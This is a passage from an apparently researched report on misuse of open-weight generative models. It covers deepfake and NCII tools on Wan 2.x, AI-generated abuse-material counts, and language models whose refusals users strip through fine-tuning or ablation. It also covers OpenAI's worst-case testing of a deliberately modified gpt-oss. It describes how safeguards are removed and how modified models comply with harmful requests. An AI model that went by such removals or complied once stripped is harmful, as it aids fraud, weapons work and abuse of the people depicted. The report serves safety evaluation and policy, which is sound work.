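| Discovery | Deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores | Remove guides; stop listing or advertising the tools |
| Infrastructure | Developer platforms, critical service providers | Remove models and ban uploaders; refuse service to dedicated sites |
| Money | Payment processors | Refuse payments |

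Civitai, a developer platform, banned the models under pressure from payment processors. Hugging Face belongs in two rows because it both stores models and runs interfaces for them. Ding and colleagues describe efforts so far as a game of whack-a-mole, in which one model or site disappears and another replaces it. After Reddit banned a deepfake forum with more than 90,000 subscribers in February 2018, many of its members moved to a dedicated site, which closed in May 2025.

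Barriers are easier to maintain when they depend on a continuing service, such as a search engine, an app store or a payment company, because the provider can refuse service each time a tool reappears under a new name. Medeiros and colleagues saw a small example on Reddit, where users advertised commercial undressing apps in return for credits. In October 2025 the most frequently mentioned app gave itself the right to cancel those credits, and mentions of it dropped sharply. Some users switched to other apps, so the overall effect is uncertain.

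In the same study, people who taught others wrote only 1.3% of the 4chan comments but had been in contact with more than half of the named users who went on to make images. The contact may not have led them to make images, since people who already intend to do so are more likely to ask for help. Guides are still a plausible target, and many of those the researchers examined had gone offline by the time they submitted their paper. Medeiros and colleagues note that the Take It Down Act does not cover people who supply the instructions and tools.

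Someone who already has a base model and an adapter on their own computer can make images without any of these services, but still needs a distribution channel to post them.

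## Wan 2.x and other open video models: what developers did and did not do

Takedowns and payment bans affect a model only after people have copies of it. The developer can act earlier, by choosing the training data and testing the model before publishing it. By 2025, when open-weight video generators were becoming good enough to make realistic clips, their developers could already see more than two years of misuse of Stable Diffusion. Kamachee and colleagues examined what ten of these developers reported doing about such misuse.

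### The first day of Wan 2.1

In early 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba released Wan 2.1, a video generator that anyone could download and modify. Hobbyists who make AI pornography adopted it within about 24 hours and shared dozens of short videos, according to 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine*. The day after the release, a user in a separate group devoted to nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) wrote that somebody had already made an adapter for generating videos of a sexual act. The user also thought Wan handled complicated movement better than HunyuanVideo, which Tencent had released in December 2024.

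People who had spent two years adapting image generators already had the groups and skills to work with Wan, and they moved to this better model when it appeared. A developer who planned to watch for misuse and then respond would have had a day to do so, and could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

Open-weight models were one source of such videos, but 404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn* attributes most of those it investigated to mainstream tools from companies with millions of dollars in venture capital. Users of these tools needed only one picture of a person and a short description of a sexual act. Downloadable models took more skill to use but cost nothing, and hobbyists wrote guides to make the process easier. The companies running the mainstream tools could have added filters. Hany Farid, who studies synthetic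 media at Berkeley, told 404 Media that filtering outputs was by then relatively standard.

### Which models people chose for sexual videos

Kamachee and colleagues compared open-weight video generators. In October 2025 they searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video generators from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month. They found ten families of models, each including all its versions and derivatives, so "Wan 2.x" covers both Wan 2.1 and 2.2. They then explored more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, most of which had no way to count search results. They settled on six Reddit forums (three for sexual content and three for other AI art and video), Civitai, and a site that archives Civitai's models.

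On each they searched for the names of the ten families. For every family they worked out its share of the hits for sexual content and its share of the other hits, and divided one by the other:

ratio = share of sexual-content hits ÷ share of other hits

Each cell in this table gives the share of other hits, then the share of sexual-content hits, with the ratio in brackets. A ratio of 2 means that a model is twice as prominent in sexual content as elsewhere. The ratio does not measure how much sexual content there is.

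| Model | Hits on Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 15.8%, 40.1% (2.54) | 41.2%, 62.0% (1.50) | 90.6%, 94.1% (1.04) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0%, 45.5% (1.90) | 8.8%, 7.8% (0.89) | No figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.7%, 6.0% (0.70) | 23.7%, 15.9% (0.67) | 3.3%, 4.9% (1.48) |
| LTX-Video | 10.9%, 0.5% (0.04) | 2.5%, 5.9% (2.33) | 6.1%, 1.0% (0.17) |
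| Mochi 1 | 4.4%, 0.2% (0.05) | 13.6%, 0.7% (0.05) | No figure |

On Reddit, Wan had 40% of the sexual-content hits but only 16% of the others. For videos on Civitai, the shares were 94% and 91%, a ratio of 1.04. This ratio could not have exceeded 1.10 (100 ÷ 90.6), because Wan already had 90.6% of the other videos and no share can exceed 100%. The low ratio mainly reflects how popular Wan had become on Civitai for videos of every kind.

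Comparing Wan with all its rivals combined avoids this ceiling. For each ordinary video on Civitai made with another model in the sample, 9.7 were made with Wan (90.62 ÷ 9.38). For sexual videos the ratio was 15.9 (94.08 ÷ 5.92), which is 1.6 times as high. The same calculation gives 2.3 times for the models on Civitai and the archive, and 3.6 times for Reddit. Wan's ratio is therefore higher for sexual content on all three measures, but the difference is smallest for the videos, the measure closest to what people actually made. Even that small difference is uncertain, because Kamachee and colleagues found the sexual videos with three explicit search terms and the ordinary ones with an empty search.

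The paper describes four families as disproportionately used for sexual content: Wan, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video. The evidence is much stronger for Wan than for the other three, because only Wan has a ratio above 1 on all three measures. HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video are each below 1 on two of them, and LTX-Video's one high ratio comes from two small shares. Since each set of shares adds up to 100%, at least one model must have a ratio above 1 unless every ratio is exactly 1.

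Reddit hits also include discussion of a model, such as complaints that it is bad at sexual content, and a name as short as "Wan" may match unrelated posts. All ten families are open-weight, so their shares cannot show whether open or hosted generators produce more of the sexual video online. Kamachee and colleagues ran the Reddit search for one hosted generator, xAI's Grok Imagine, which had a ratio of only 0.58 a few weeks before the mass misuse of Grok's image editor.

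### What the ten developers reported

Alibaba filtered Wan's training data for sexual content. *Wan* (2025), the model's technical report, states in one sentence that an internal safety model scored all the data and that the researchers filtered it based on the scores. That sentence appears among quality checks, such as a test for visual appeal and a rule against clips shorter than four seconds. The report also explains that the researchers sorted data into 100 clusters and graded videos into six levels of motion quality. Kamachee and colleagues found no comparable detail about the safety filter and got no reply when they asked Alibaba for it.

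Without a threshold or an error rate, outsiders cannot tell why the filter did so little. It may have let too much through, or it may have worked until users trained the missing content back in. A stricter filter would help in the first case, but the second would require a model that resists retraining. The adapter from Wan's first day fits the second explanation, since people often train adapters for things a model does poorly. But a community used to making adapters might have made one anyway.

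Kamachee and colleagues searched the ten developers' published documents for five kinds of measure. They focused on safeguards that users cannot easily remove, so they did not include external filters.

| Measure | Developers reporting it | Who and how |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from training data | 2 of 10 | Wan, in one sentence; CogVideoX, only by email |
| Safeguards trained into the model | 0 of 10 | |
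| Tests of the model's ability to make sexual content | 2 of 10 | Cosmos, in its technical report; CogVideoX, only by email |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 | |
| Licence terms against NCII | 5 of 10 | Stable Video Diffusion, Stable Virtual Camera, HunyuanVideo, AnimateDiff-Lightning, Cosmos |

The developers of LTX-Video, SeedVR2 and Mochi 1 reported nothing under any of the five headings. Licence terms were the most common measure, and they are the easiest for a user to ignore. Stable Video Diffusion's licence has two sections against NCII, and the model had the largest share of sexual-content hits on Reddit.

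None of the ten developers reported testing a model after fine-tuning it to produce sexual content. An inability argument depends on such a test, so none of them had published the evidence needed to make one.

The entry for safeguards trained into the model covers "unlearning", training that suppresses a particular ability. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that a little fine-tuning or a cleverly worded prompt can partly reverse most current unlearning methods. Researchers have mainly tested these methods on image generators, though developers can also apply them to video.

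In a staged release, the developer first hosts the model for a limited group, watches what they ask for, and publishes the weights only after dealing with the problems. Hosting Wan for a few weeks might have revealed the demand that became obvious within a day of publication. Kamachee and colleagues concede that staged release can burden small developers and academics more than large companies, but Alibaba is a large company and has little excuse on those grounds.

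A developer may have taken precautions without reporting them. CogVideoX's developers had filtered their data and tested the model, but said so only when asked. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers, and only CogVideoX's replied. They also read only English-language documents, although several of the developers work mainly in other languages. A company can benefit from not reporting its safeguards, because a published safeguard gives critics something to examine. Alibaba's one sentence exposed it to the charge that its filter had failed, while Mochi 1's developers had made no testable claim.

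The survey can't show which precautions work. Wan's developers reported filtering, but users made more sexual videos with Wan than with any other model in the Civitai count. Mochi 1 hardly appears in the sexual-content results, though its developers reported no precautions. How well each model makes videos probably matters more to users than what its developers wrote. But an unreported safeguard can't support a safety argument, which needs evidence that people outside the company can check.

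Legislators are starting to give developers a reason to keep such evidence. Kamachee and colleagues cite an Arkansas law of April 2025 that lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer had no "reasonable safeguards" against them. A developer with no record of filtering or testing would have little evidence to show a court that it had such safeguards.

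### Thirteen videos in 2024, 3,443 in 2025

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. According to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, it found 13 AI-generated videos of such material in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos its analysts assessed that year.

Journalists and researchers have often repeated a percentage instead. In January 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) announced a rise of 26,362%, based on a slightly earlier count of 3,440. The arithmetic is correct, since (3,440 − 13) ÷ 13 is about 263.6. But if analysts had found 26 videos in 2024 instead of 13, the percentage would have halved to about 13,100%, even though the increase would still have been more than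 3,400 videos.

The combined total of images and videos rose much less. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts it at 8,029 in 2025, up 14%, which implies about 7,040 in 2024. Subtracting the videos leaves about 7,030 still images in 2024 and 4,590 in 2025, a fall of about a third. Some offenders may have switched from stills to video as the generators improved. These are counts of what analysts found, so they may also reflect a change in where analysts looked.

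Still images then increased again. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025 (slightly fewer than the subtraction gives). InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) notes that the new count covers stills only. It adds that children had already made 420 reports to a removal service in 2026 about explicit images of themselves that they believed to be fake or altered, more than the 397 in all of 2025.

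These totals do not show which generator made the material, so Wan's contribution is unknown. The Internet Watch Foundation describes websites that make such videos from a single picture, and offenders who share AI models of known victims. So even if their safeguards held, cautious developers of downloadable models could prevent only part of the harm.

In Britain, developers who test for this ability may also be committing an offence if they accidentally produce criminal imagery. According to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the government proposed a legal defence in November 2025 for AI developers and designated bodies such as the IWF. Developers can reduce the legal risk by testing with a harmless stand-in, as Creţu and colleagues did with pictures of children wearing glasses.

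### When a careless release is already public

According to what Kamachee and colleagues call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, the next developer of a video generator would protect no one by filtering its data carefully and training the model to resist modification, because people who want sexual videos of a classmate can still download Wan. On this view, the developer would only spend money and perhaps make its model worse at drawing people.

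Stability AI's releases offer some evidence that filtering the data for one model may have little lasting effect, even at the same developer. The company filtered the data for Stable Diffusion 2 but described no such filter when it published SDXL in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues counted 19,015 sexual-content models built on SDXL.

Kamachee and colleagues reply that safeguards can reduce harm without stopping everyone. Extra steps discourage people with little skill or motivation, and many of those who make NCII are teenagers. Safeguards also prevent some accidental sexual output and make it easier for the law to single out people who deliberately remove them. They argue that early releases matter more than later ones because users build tools and habits around whatever is available first.

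This reply is stronger when the new model is much better than Wan, because a safeguard that holds then keeps offenders on the older model and its less convincing videos. They lose nothing by ignoring a new model that is no better. In early 2025, Wan was itself the much better model. The user who welcomed it already had HunyuanVideo and wanted better movement. If Wan had resisted sexual use, that user would have had to wait for another developer to release something as good. HunyuanVideo had been out for less than three months, so the wait might have been short, but even a short delay spares some people.

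The point about teenagers is less convincing when applied to developers. Most teenagers don't fine-tune video models, but they can use an app or website that someone else built. A model that is harder to modify makes more work for whoever builds the app, but if that person succeeds, the teenager faces no obstacle.

### What the piracy studies support

Kamachee and colleagues cite research on digital piracy as evidence that imperfect barriers work. Their source for the 11–14% rise in legal sales after the removal of pirate links is a 2023 Hudson Institute policy memo by Michael Smith, who co-wrote several of the studies it reviews. In the memo, the figure of just over 14% comes from a study of e-books alone. Another study found that people bought more films legally when pirate links disappeared from the first page of search results, even though they remained on later pages.

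The memo also describes Britain's blocks on pirate websites. Blocking only The Pirate Bay did not increase legal viewing, because people went to other pirate sites. Blocks on 19 sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014 raised the use of legal subscription services by 7–12%. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* reports that after the 19-site block, visits to paid services rose by 3.5% among the lightest users of the blocked sites and by 23.6% among the heaviest. This pattern makes it more likely that the blocks caused the increase.

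If only one developer is careful, users can switch to another developer's models, much as they could turn to other sites when courts blocked only The Pirate Bay. This part of the evidence therefore favours the objection. It supports Kamachee and colleagues only if many developers and platforms act together.

The memo includes one exception. Closing Megaupload, then the largest site of its kind for storing pirated files, raised three film studios' digital revenue by 6.5–8.5%, even though the films remained available elsewhere. Wan is similarly dominant on Civitai, so safeguards on Wan alone might have made a difference if Alibaba had built them in before release. But unlike the authorities, who could take Megaupload's files offline, Alibaba cannot withdraw the copies of Wan that people have saved.

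Piracy also differs from NCII in ways that weaken the comparison. Someone who cannot find a pirated film can pay for a legal copy, but nobody sells a legal substitute for a fake sexual video of a colleague. Pirates also faced the inconvenience that changed their behaviour each time they wanted a new film, whereas a Wan user may face it only once, because someone with a working generator needs no further downloads.

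A rise in sales also doesn't measure how much piracy fell. If a book sells 1,000 copies and people pirate 5,000, a 14% rise in sales is 140 copies. Even if all 140 buyers would otherwise have pirated the book, that is less than 3% of the pirated copies. Piracy could have fallen further, because some people may give up without buying the book, but sales figures don't count them.

The studies show that inconvenience changes what some people do, even when they could get around it. This is enough to justify a safeguard that is easy to add, since each video it prevents may spare someone serious harm. But to justify a lower occurrence score in a hazard analysis, a developer would need to measure how many people the safeguard stops.

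## Language models whose refusals have been removed

The safeguards on image and video generators are mostly separate filters or gaps in the training data. Language models also rely on refusal, which is part of the weights. A user can't simply delete it like a filter, but removing it still takes few resources.

### What removal costs

A language model learns most of what it knows before its developer trains it to refuse requests, and refusal training leaves most of that knowledge in place. Stokel-Walker describes a 2024 discovery by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses. This helps explain why removing refusals need not damage the rest of the model.

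*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200, using technology available in 2024. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a test in which researchers successfully tampered with all 21 of the popular open-weight language models they tried.

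Refusals can also weaken by accident. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) trained one of Meta's Llama models on a small set of safe answers, many of which were refusals. The model then answered 74% of harmful biology questions, up from 0% before the training.

### 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face

Hugging Face stores a model's files on a page called a repository. Sokhansanj searched the names, tags and descriptions of repositories for words that uploaders use to advertise missing safeguards, then discarded duplicates and other kinds of model, such as image generators. This left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts in September 2025. Users had downloaded them 43.1 million times, nearly three times the total that Hawkins and colleagues found for Civitai's celebrity models. But a single unmodified model from Alibaba had 38.4 million downloads, so the modified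 models were a small part of the site.

The number of different modified models is smaller than 8,608, because many repositories contain compressed copies of other people's models for use on home computers. One account hosted 1,593 repositories. The search also included some broad terms, such as those for models that play fictional characters, so some uploaders may never have tried to remove refusals. But it missed modified models that uploaders had described in other words. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags meaning that someone had removed their safeguards. The two counts used different search terms, so the lower figure does not establish a decline.

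The top five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads, and the top 20 supplied 85.8%. Banning the most active uploaders, as Hawkins and colleagues suggested for Civitai, could therefore disrupt much of this supply too.

Sokhansanj then tested 20 modified and five unmodified models on 50 unsafe requests. In the September 2025 preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the unmodified models complied with 18.8% of the requests on average and the modified ones with 74.1%. The journal version, published a month later, gives 19.2% and 80.0%. An AI model graded the answers in both versions. The later figures are more reliable because their grader agreed with Sokhansanj about whether a model had complied in 99.7% of 300 sample answers, compared with 89.0% for the earlier grader.

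Many of the 20 modified models had no unmodified counterpart among the five, so the figures don't compare the same models before and after modification. Five models is also a small sample, and one of them, a DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of the requests in the journal version, while the other four averaged about 14%. The gap between the two groups is still far too large for these problems to explain.

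The requests covered fraud, disinformation, discrimination, hacking, drugs and self-harm, but not biological weapons. Nearly half concerned Chinese rules, and some of those asked for political speech that is lawful in many other countries, such as support for Taiwan's sovereignty, so complying with them is not always harmful. Compliance increased more for requests that are dangerous anywhere. The unmodified models complied with almost none of the requests for harmful instructions, while the modified ones complied with more than 75%. However, the grader counted vague answers as compliance and did not check whether the instructions would work.

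Modified models with 14 billion weights sometimes complied as often as those with 70 billion. But a model that answers every question may still get many wrong, and larger models generally know more.

### Accuracy times compliance

Dombrowski and colleagues, at the non-profit FAR.AI, measured knowledge and compliance separately. They tested knowledge with almost 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are related to weapons and attacks but are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. To measure compliance, they wrote more than 1,100 openly harmful questions with the help of an AI model and used an automatic grader to decide whether each model had answered or refused. They then multiplied the two results:

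effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is the score after someone removes the safeguards minus the score before. For example, a model that answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 10% of harmful requests scores 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07. If modification raises compliance to 95% and leaves accuracy at 70%, the score becomes 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, which is 9.5 times as high, and the gap is 0.595.

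Dombrowski and colleagues applied the measure to Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in sizes from 0.5 to 405 billion weights. The scores in this table are calculated from their biology results for one method of removing refusals, which they tried on every model. The gaps are calculated before rounding.

| Model and number of weights | Accuracy, before and after | Compliance, before and after | Score, before and after | Safety gap |
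|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.02, 0.58 | 0.01, 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.03, 0.70 | 0.02, 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.00, 0.73 | 0.00, 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.78 | 0.15, 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.03, 0.80 | 0.03, 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.51, 0.45 | 0.74, 0.51 | 0.38, 0.23 | −0.15 |
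| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.75, 0.79 | 0.50, 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.43, 0.98 | 0.32, 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.81, 0.82 | 0.20, 0.95 | 0.16, 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.21, 0.92 | 0.18, 0.77 | 0.60 |

They conclude that the gap widens as models get larger. The table broadly supports this, although the gap dips for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which already answered 18% of the harmful questions before it was modified.

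But a model can be unsafe even when the gap between its scores before and after removal is small. The two smallest Qwen models answered about three quarters of the harmful questions before anyone modified them, so there was little refusal to remove. The gap widens with size in the Qwen family in large part because the larger models refused more to begin with. For a hazard analysis of a downloadable model, the score after removal is more useful than the gap. That score also rises with size in both families, though it levels off between the two largest Qwen models.

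A model that guessed every answer and never refused would still score about 0.25, because each knowledge question has four possible answers. Dombrowski and colleagues also caution that the score may be too high if models know less about truly dangerous questions than about the harmless ones in the test. A model that picks the right answer from four may also be unable to guide someone through difficult laboratory work.

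The two families date from 2024, and their developers did not design the refusals to survive tampering. Dombrowski and colleagues note that a model trained to resist modification might have a smaller gap, although later work found such safeguards fairly brittle.

Removing refusals with the method used for the table typically lowered ratings of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, and by less for the largest models. Another method had almost no effect on quality.

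### Refusal tests and knowledge tests

A refusal test can rank two downloadable models in the wrong order. Before modification, the 405-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 3% of the harmful biology questions and the 70-billion model with 18%, so a developer might conclude that the larger one was much safer. After modification, the larger model scored slightly higher than the smaller one, 0.68 against 0.64. The knowledge test would have predicted this, since the larger model got 85% of the questions right both before and after modification.

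A low refusal rate is still a reason for concern, because many people will use the model as they downloaded it. But a high refusal rate is weak evidence of what a determined user can get from the model, because that user can remove the refusals and share the modified version with anyone. A knowledge test provides much stronger evidence, because the knowledge remains after the refusals are removed.

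In the reworked FMEA of the image generator, severity was the only factor the developer could still reduce after giving users the filters. For a language model, severity depends largely on what the model knows and can do. Poor results on a knowledge test therefore support an inability argument but are not enough to complete it, because users can train the model further or give it documents.

In July 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI did test a deliberately modified version of the model.

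### Meta's and Google's replies in 2026

*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times article published in May and republished by The Irish Times, describes how reporters removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. Working with Alice, an AI safety group, they found that modified models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The maker of one removal tool told them that people had used it to create more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

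The reporters established that the models complied, but the article does not report how accurate the answers were, so it is weak evidence about the accuracy part of Dombrowski and colleagues' measure. One question was about the lethal dose of a poison, which toxicology references also give.

Google replied that removing refusals was "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that its models went through rigorous safety evaluations before launch. It did not say whether those evaluations included modified versions. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses what its open models can do before release and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk, unless it finds sufficient mitigations. This is partly an inability argument, and removing the refusals does not refute it. The argument would fail if Meta counted refusal among the mitigations, because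 users can remove it.

GitHub, which hosted the tool the reporters used, said it prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks. It allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and benefits security researchers overall.

More capable models soon became available without refusals. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and by the end of the month a Palo Alto startup was selling access to a version without many of the usual safeguards, according to Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September and found that it wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed complied with every harmful request. These results are more worrying than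 the answers the Financial Times obtained because they concern practical ability as well as compliance.

Hugging Face prohibits models designed for cyberattacks, but a model that never refuses may have been designed for something else. In October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for attacks. The same uploader's other modified models remained, including another version of GLM-5.3 with a less explicit name. The company did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it treated them differently. If it based the decision on the name, uploaders can avoid removal by choosing a less explicit one.

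### The case for models that do not refuse

Safety researchers need models whose refusals have been removed. Dombrowski and colleagues had to remove refusals to measure the gap, and a developer cannot find out whether a model can do a task if it refuses the task. People who defend computer networks have a similar need, since they must sometimes write an attack to test whether a system would withstand it.

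Some people want these models because ordinary ones refuse too much. A novelist may need help writing a convincing criminal, and a nurse may need to know which dose of a drug is fatal. Refusals may also reflect the laws of the developer's country rather than the user's. Sokhansanj's results only modestly support this last complaint, because even unmodified Chinese models often answered requests that touched on Chinese rules about social stability.

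Others object to refusal on principle. The maker of the removal tool calls safety training "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removing it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". On this view, adults may ask what they like and are responsible for what they do with the answers. The argument is strongest when only the user bears the consequences, and much weaker when the user wants to defraud or harass somebody else, who has not agreed to the risk.

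None of these arguments clearly requires anyone to publish a model without refusals for everybody. A research group can modify its own copy and keep it private. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this differs from distributing such models on a mass scale. Private modification does little for the novelist or the nurse, who may not know how to do it. Sokhansanj suggests letting users adjust a model to their own values, so that fewer feel compelled to download one with no restrictions. Like reducing overblocking in an image filter, this would not affect people who intend harm.

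Arditi, whose research made it easier to understand refusal, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about these models.

### Evidence of harm compared with NCII

The evidence of misuse is much more direct for image generators than for language models without refusals, and includes the thousands of sexual images that Cui and colleagues found on a single forum board. For the language models, Sokhansanj, Dombrowski and colleagues, and the Financial Times report how many there are and what they will answer, but not how many people the models have harmed. Sokhansanj cites researchers who showed, in a demonstration rather than a crime, that such a model could help to develop ransomware.

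The 43.1 million downloads do not show how many people use these models to cause harm. Hugging Face counts a file again when the same person downloads it to a new machine, and many users may only want fiction or frank conversation. Unlike an adapter made to depict a particular actress, a general-purpose language model does not identify anyone its users could harm.

Harm from text is also harder to trace. People often post NCII where researchers can count it, but researchers cannot tell from a fraudulent email which model wrote it, or whether a model did. The lack of a count is therefore weak evidence that the harm is rare, but it leaves an analyst with less basis for an occurrence score than for NCII. The analyst should say so instead of basing the score on the number of downloads.

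Someone who gets an answer about a biological weapon from a language model still needs materials, equipment and skill, whereas an image generator that produces NCII has already done most of what the offender wanted. Barriers that do not depend on the model can therefore be placed at the later steps. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recommend, for example, stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would work equally well whether or not the customer's model had been trained to refuse. Fewer such barriers exist for a scam message, because the text is ready to send as soon as the model has written it.

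## gpt-oss: testing a deliberately modified model before release

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its researchers removed the larger model's refusals and trained it to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. The results helped the company decide whether to release the original. No other developer of a leading open-weight model was known to have reported anything so close to a hazard analysis that assumes the safeguards will be removed.

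OpenAI tested a deliberately modified version of gpt-oss before release because it could neither add protections nor revoke access afterwards, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They point out that other developers had estimated harm from how often the released model refused unsafe prompts, which doesn't account for changes users might make to the model later.

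In FMEA terms, the researchers treated removal of the safeguards as certain and measured the severity. They did not attempt the rest of a hazard analysis, such as listing the people who could be harmed or estimating how many users would misuse the model.

### Two risk areas and a well-funded attacker

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model has "High" capability if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues tested biology and cybersecurity but left out self-improvement, because the model was not close to High in that area and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

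The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more. Such an attacker could retrain gpt-oss substantially but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of processor time to train the larger model. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's most effective training methods, which few real attackers would have.

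OpenAI trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. By the end, it refused almost none of them and did about as well as before on general science questions. OpenAI also trained it to perform better on biology tasks, for which it could search the web, or on hacking exercises. The company did not release the modified versions.

The researchers compared the results with the scores of human experts and of o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged below High. They also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

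### What the modified model could do

The biology tests mostly used harmless questions about skills that someone making a weapon would also need. This table combines results from the paper and the model card.

| Biology test | Human score | Modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (expert at the 80th percentile); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
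| Correcting errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median expert) | Below |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (expert at the 80th percentile) | Below |

The unmodified gpt-oss scored about zero on the long answers because it refused to give them. After the modification, it did better than the experts.

The modified model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and on that one it was one point ahead. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On these, the modified model scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. The paper's summary that the modified model underperforms o3 is therefore a little too simple for biology.

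The modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but usually not by much. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek on published protocols. All four models were too close to separate on the long answers. The modified gpt-oss was clearly ahead only on the unpublished protocols, where the original version was clearly ahead too.

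The extra training did little to improve the model's cybersecurity skills. On professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text, the modified model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original was within the margin of error. In a harder test, no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. The original gpt-oss had never refused these exercises, so removing its refusals could not help. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

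### The two steps of the argument

OpenAI's case for publishing gpt-oss had two steps. In the first, an inability argument, OpenAI argued that even a well-equipped attacker could not raise the model to High capability in either area. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed.

The second step concerned marginal risk, the extra harm that a release causes compared with what people could do anyway:

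marginal risk = risk if the developer publishes − risk if it does not

If a novice can already download a model that gives dangerous help, a second, equally capable model adds little risk. OpenAI found that, on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored close to the modified gpt-oss. It concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance what open models could do. Wallace and colleagues say they gave this comparison more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could do so little after publishing the weights.

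This is a more careful version of the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument about video generators, because it requires the developer to measure what is already available. It also suits open-weight models in one respect, because a developer can count on attackers still having today's models next year.

The comparison was stricter on gpt-oss than on the three rival models, because Wallace and colleagues had trained only their own model to be dangerous. The other three would probably have scored higher with similar training. This makes the second step more convincing.

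But models with equal test scores can pose different risks. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored other differences, such as how easy a model is to run or fine-tune. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single high-end processor, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. If a new model is no more capable than existing ones but runs on much cheaper equipment, it may reach people who could not use the others. Anyone comparing only the scores would then wrongly put its marginal risk at zero.

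Wallace and colleagues say that the test results "contributed to our decision to release the model". They say OpenAI also considers threat models and available safeguards when it judges a model's risk.

### How hard the testers tried

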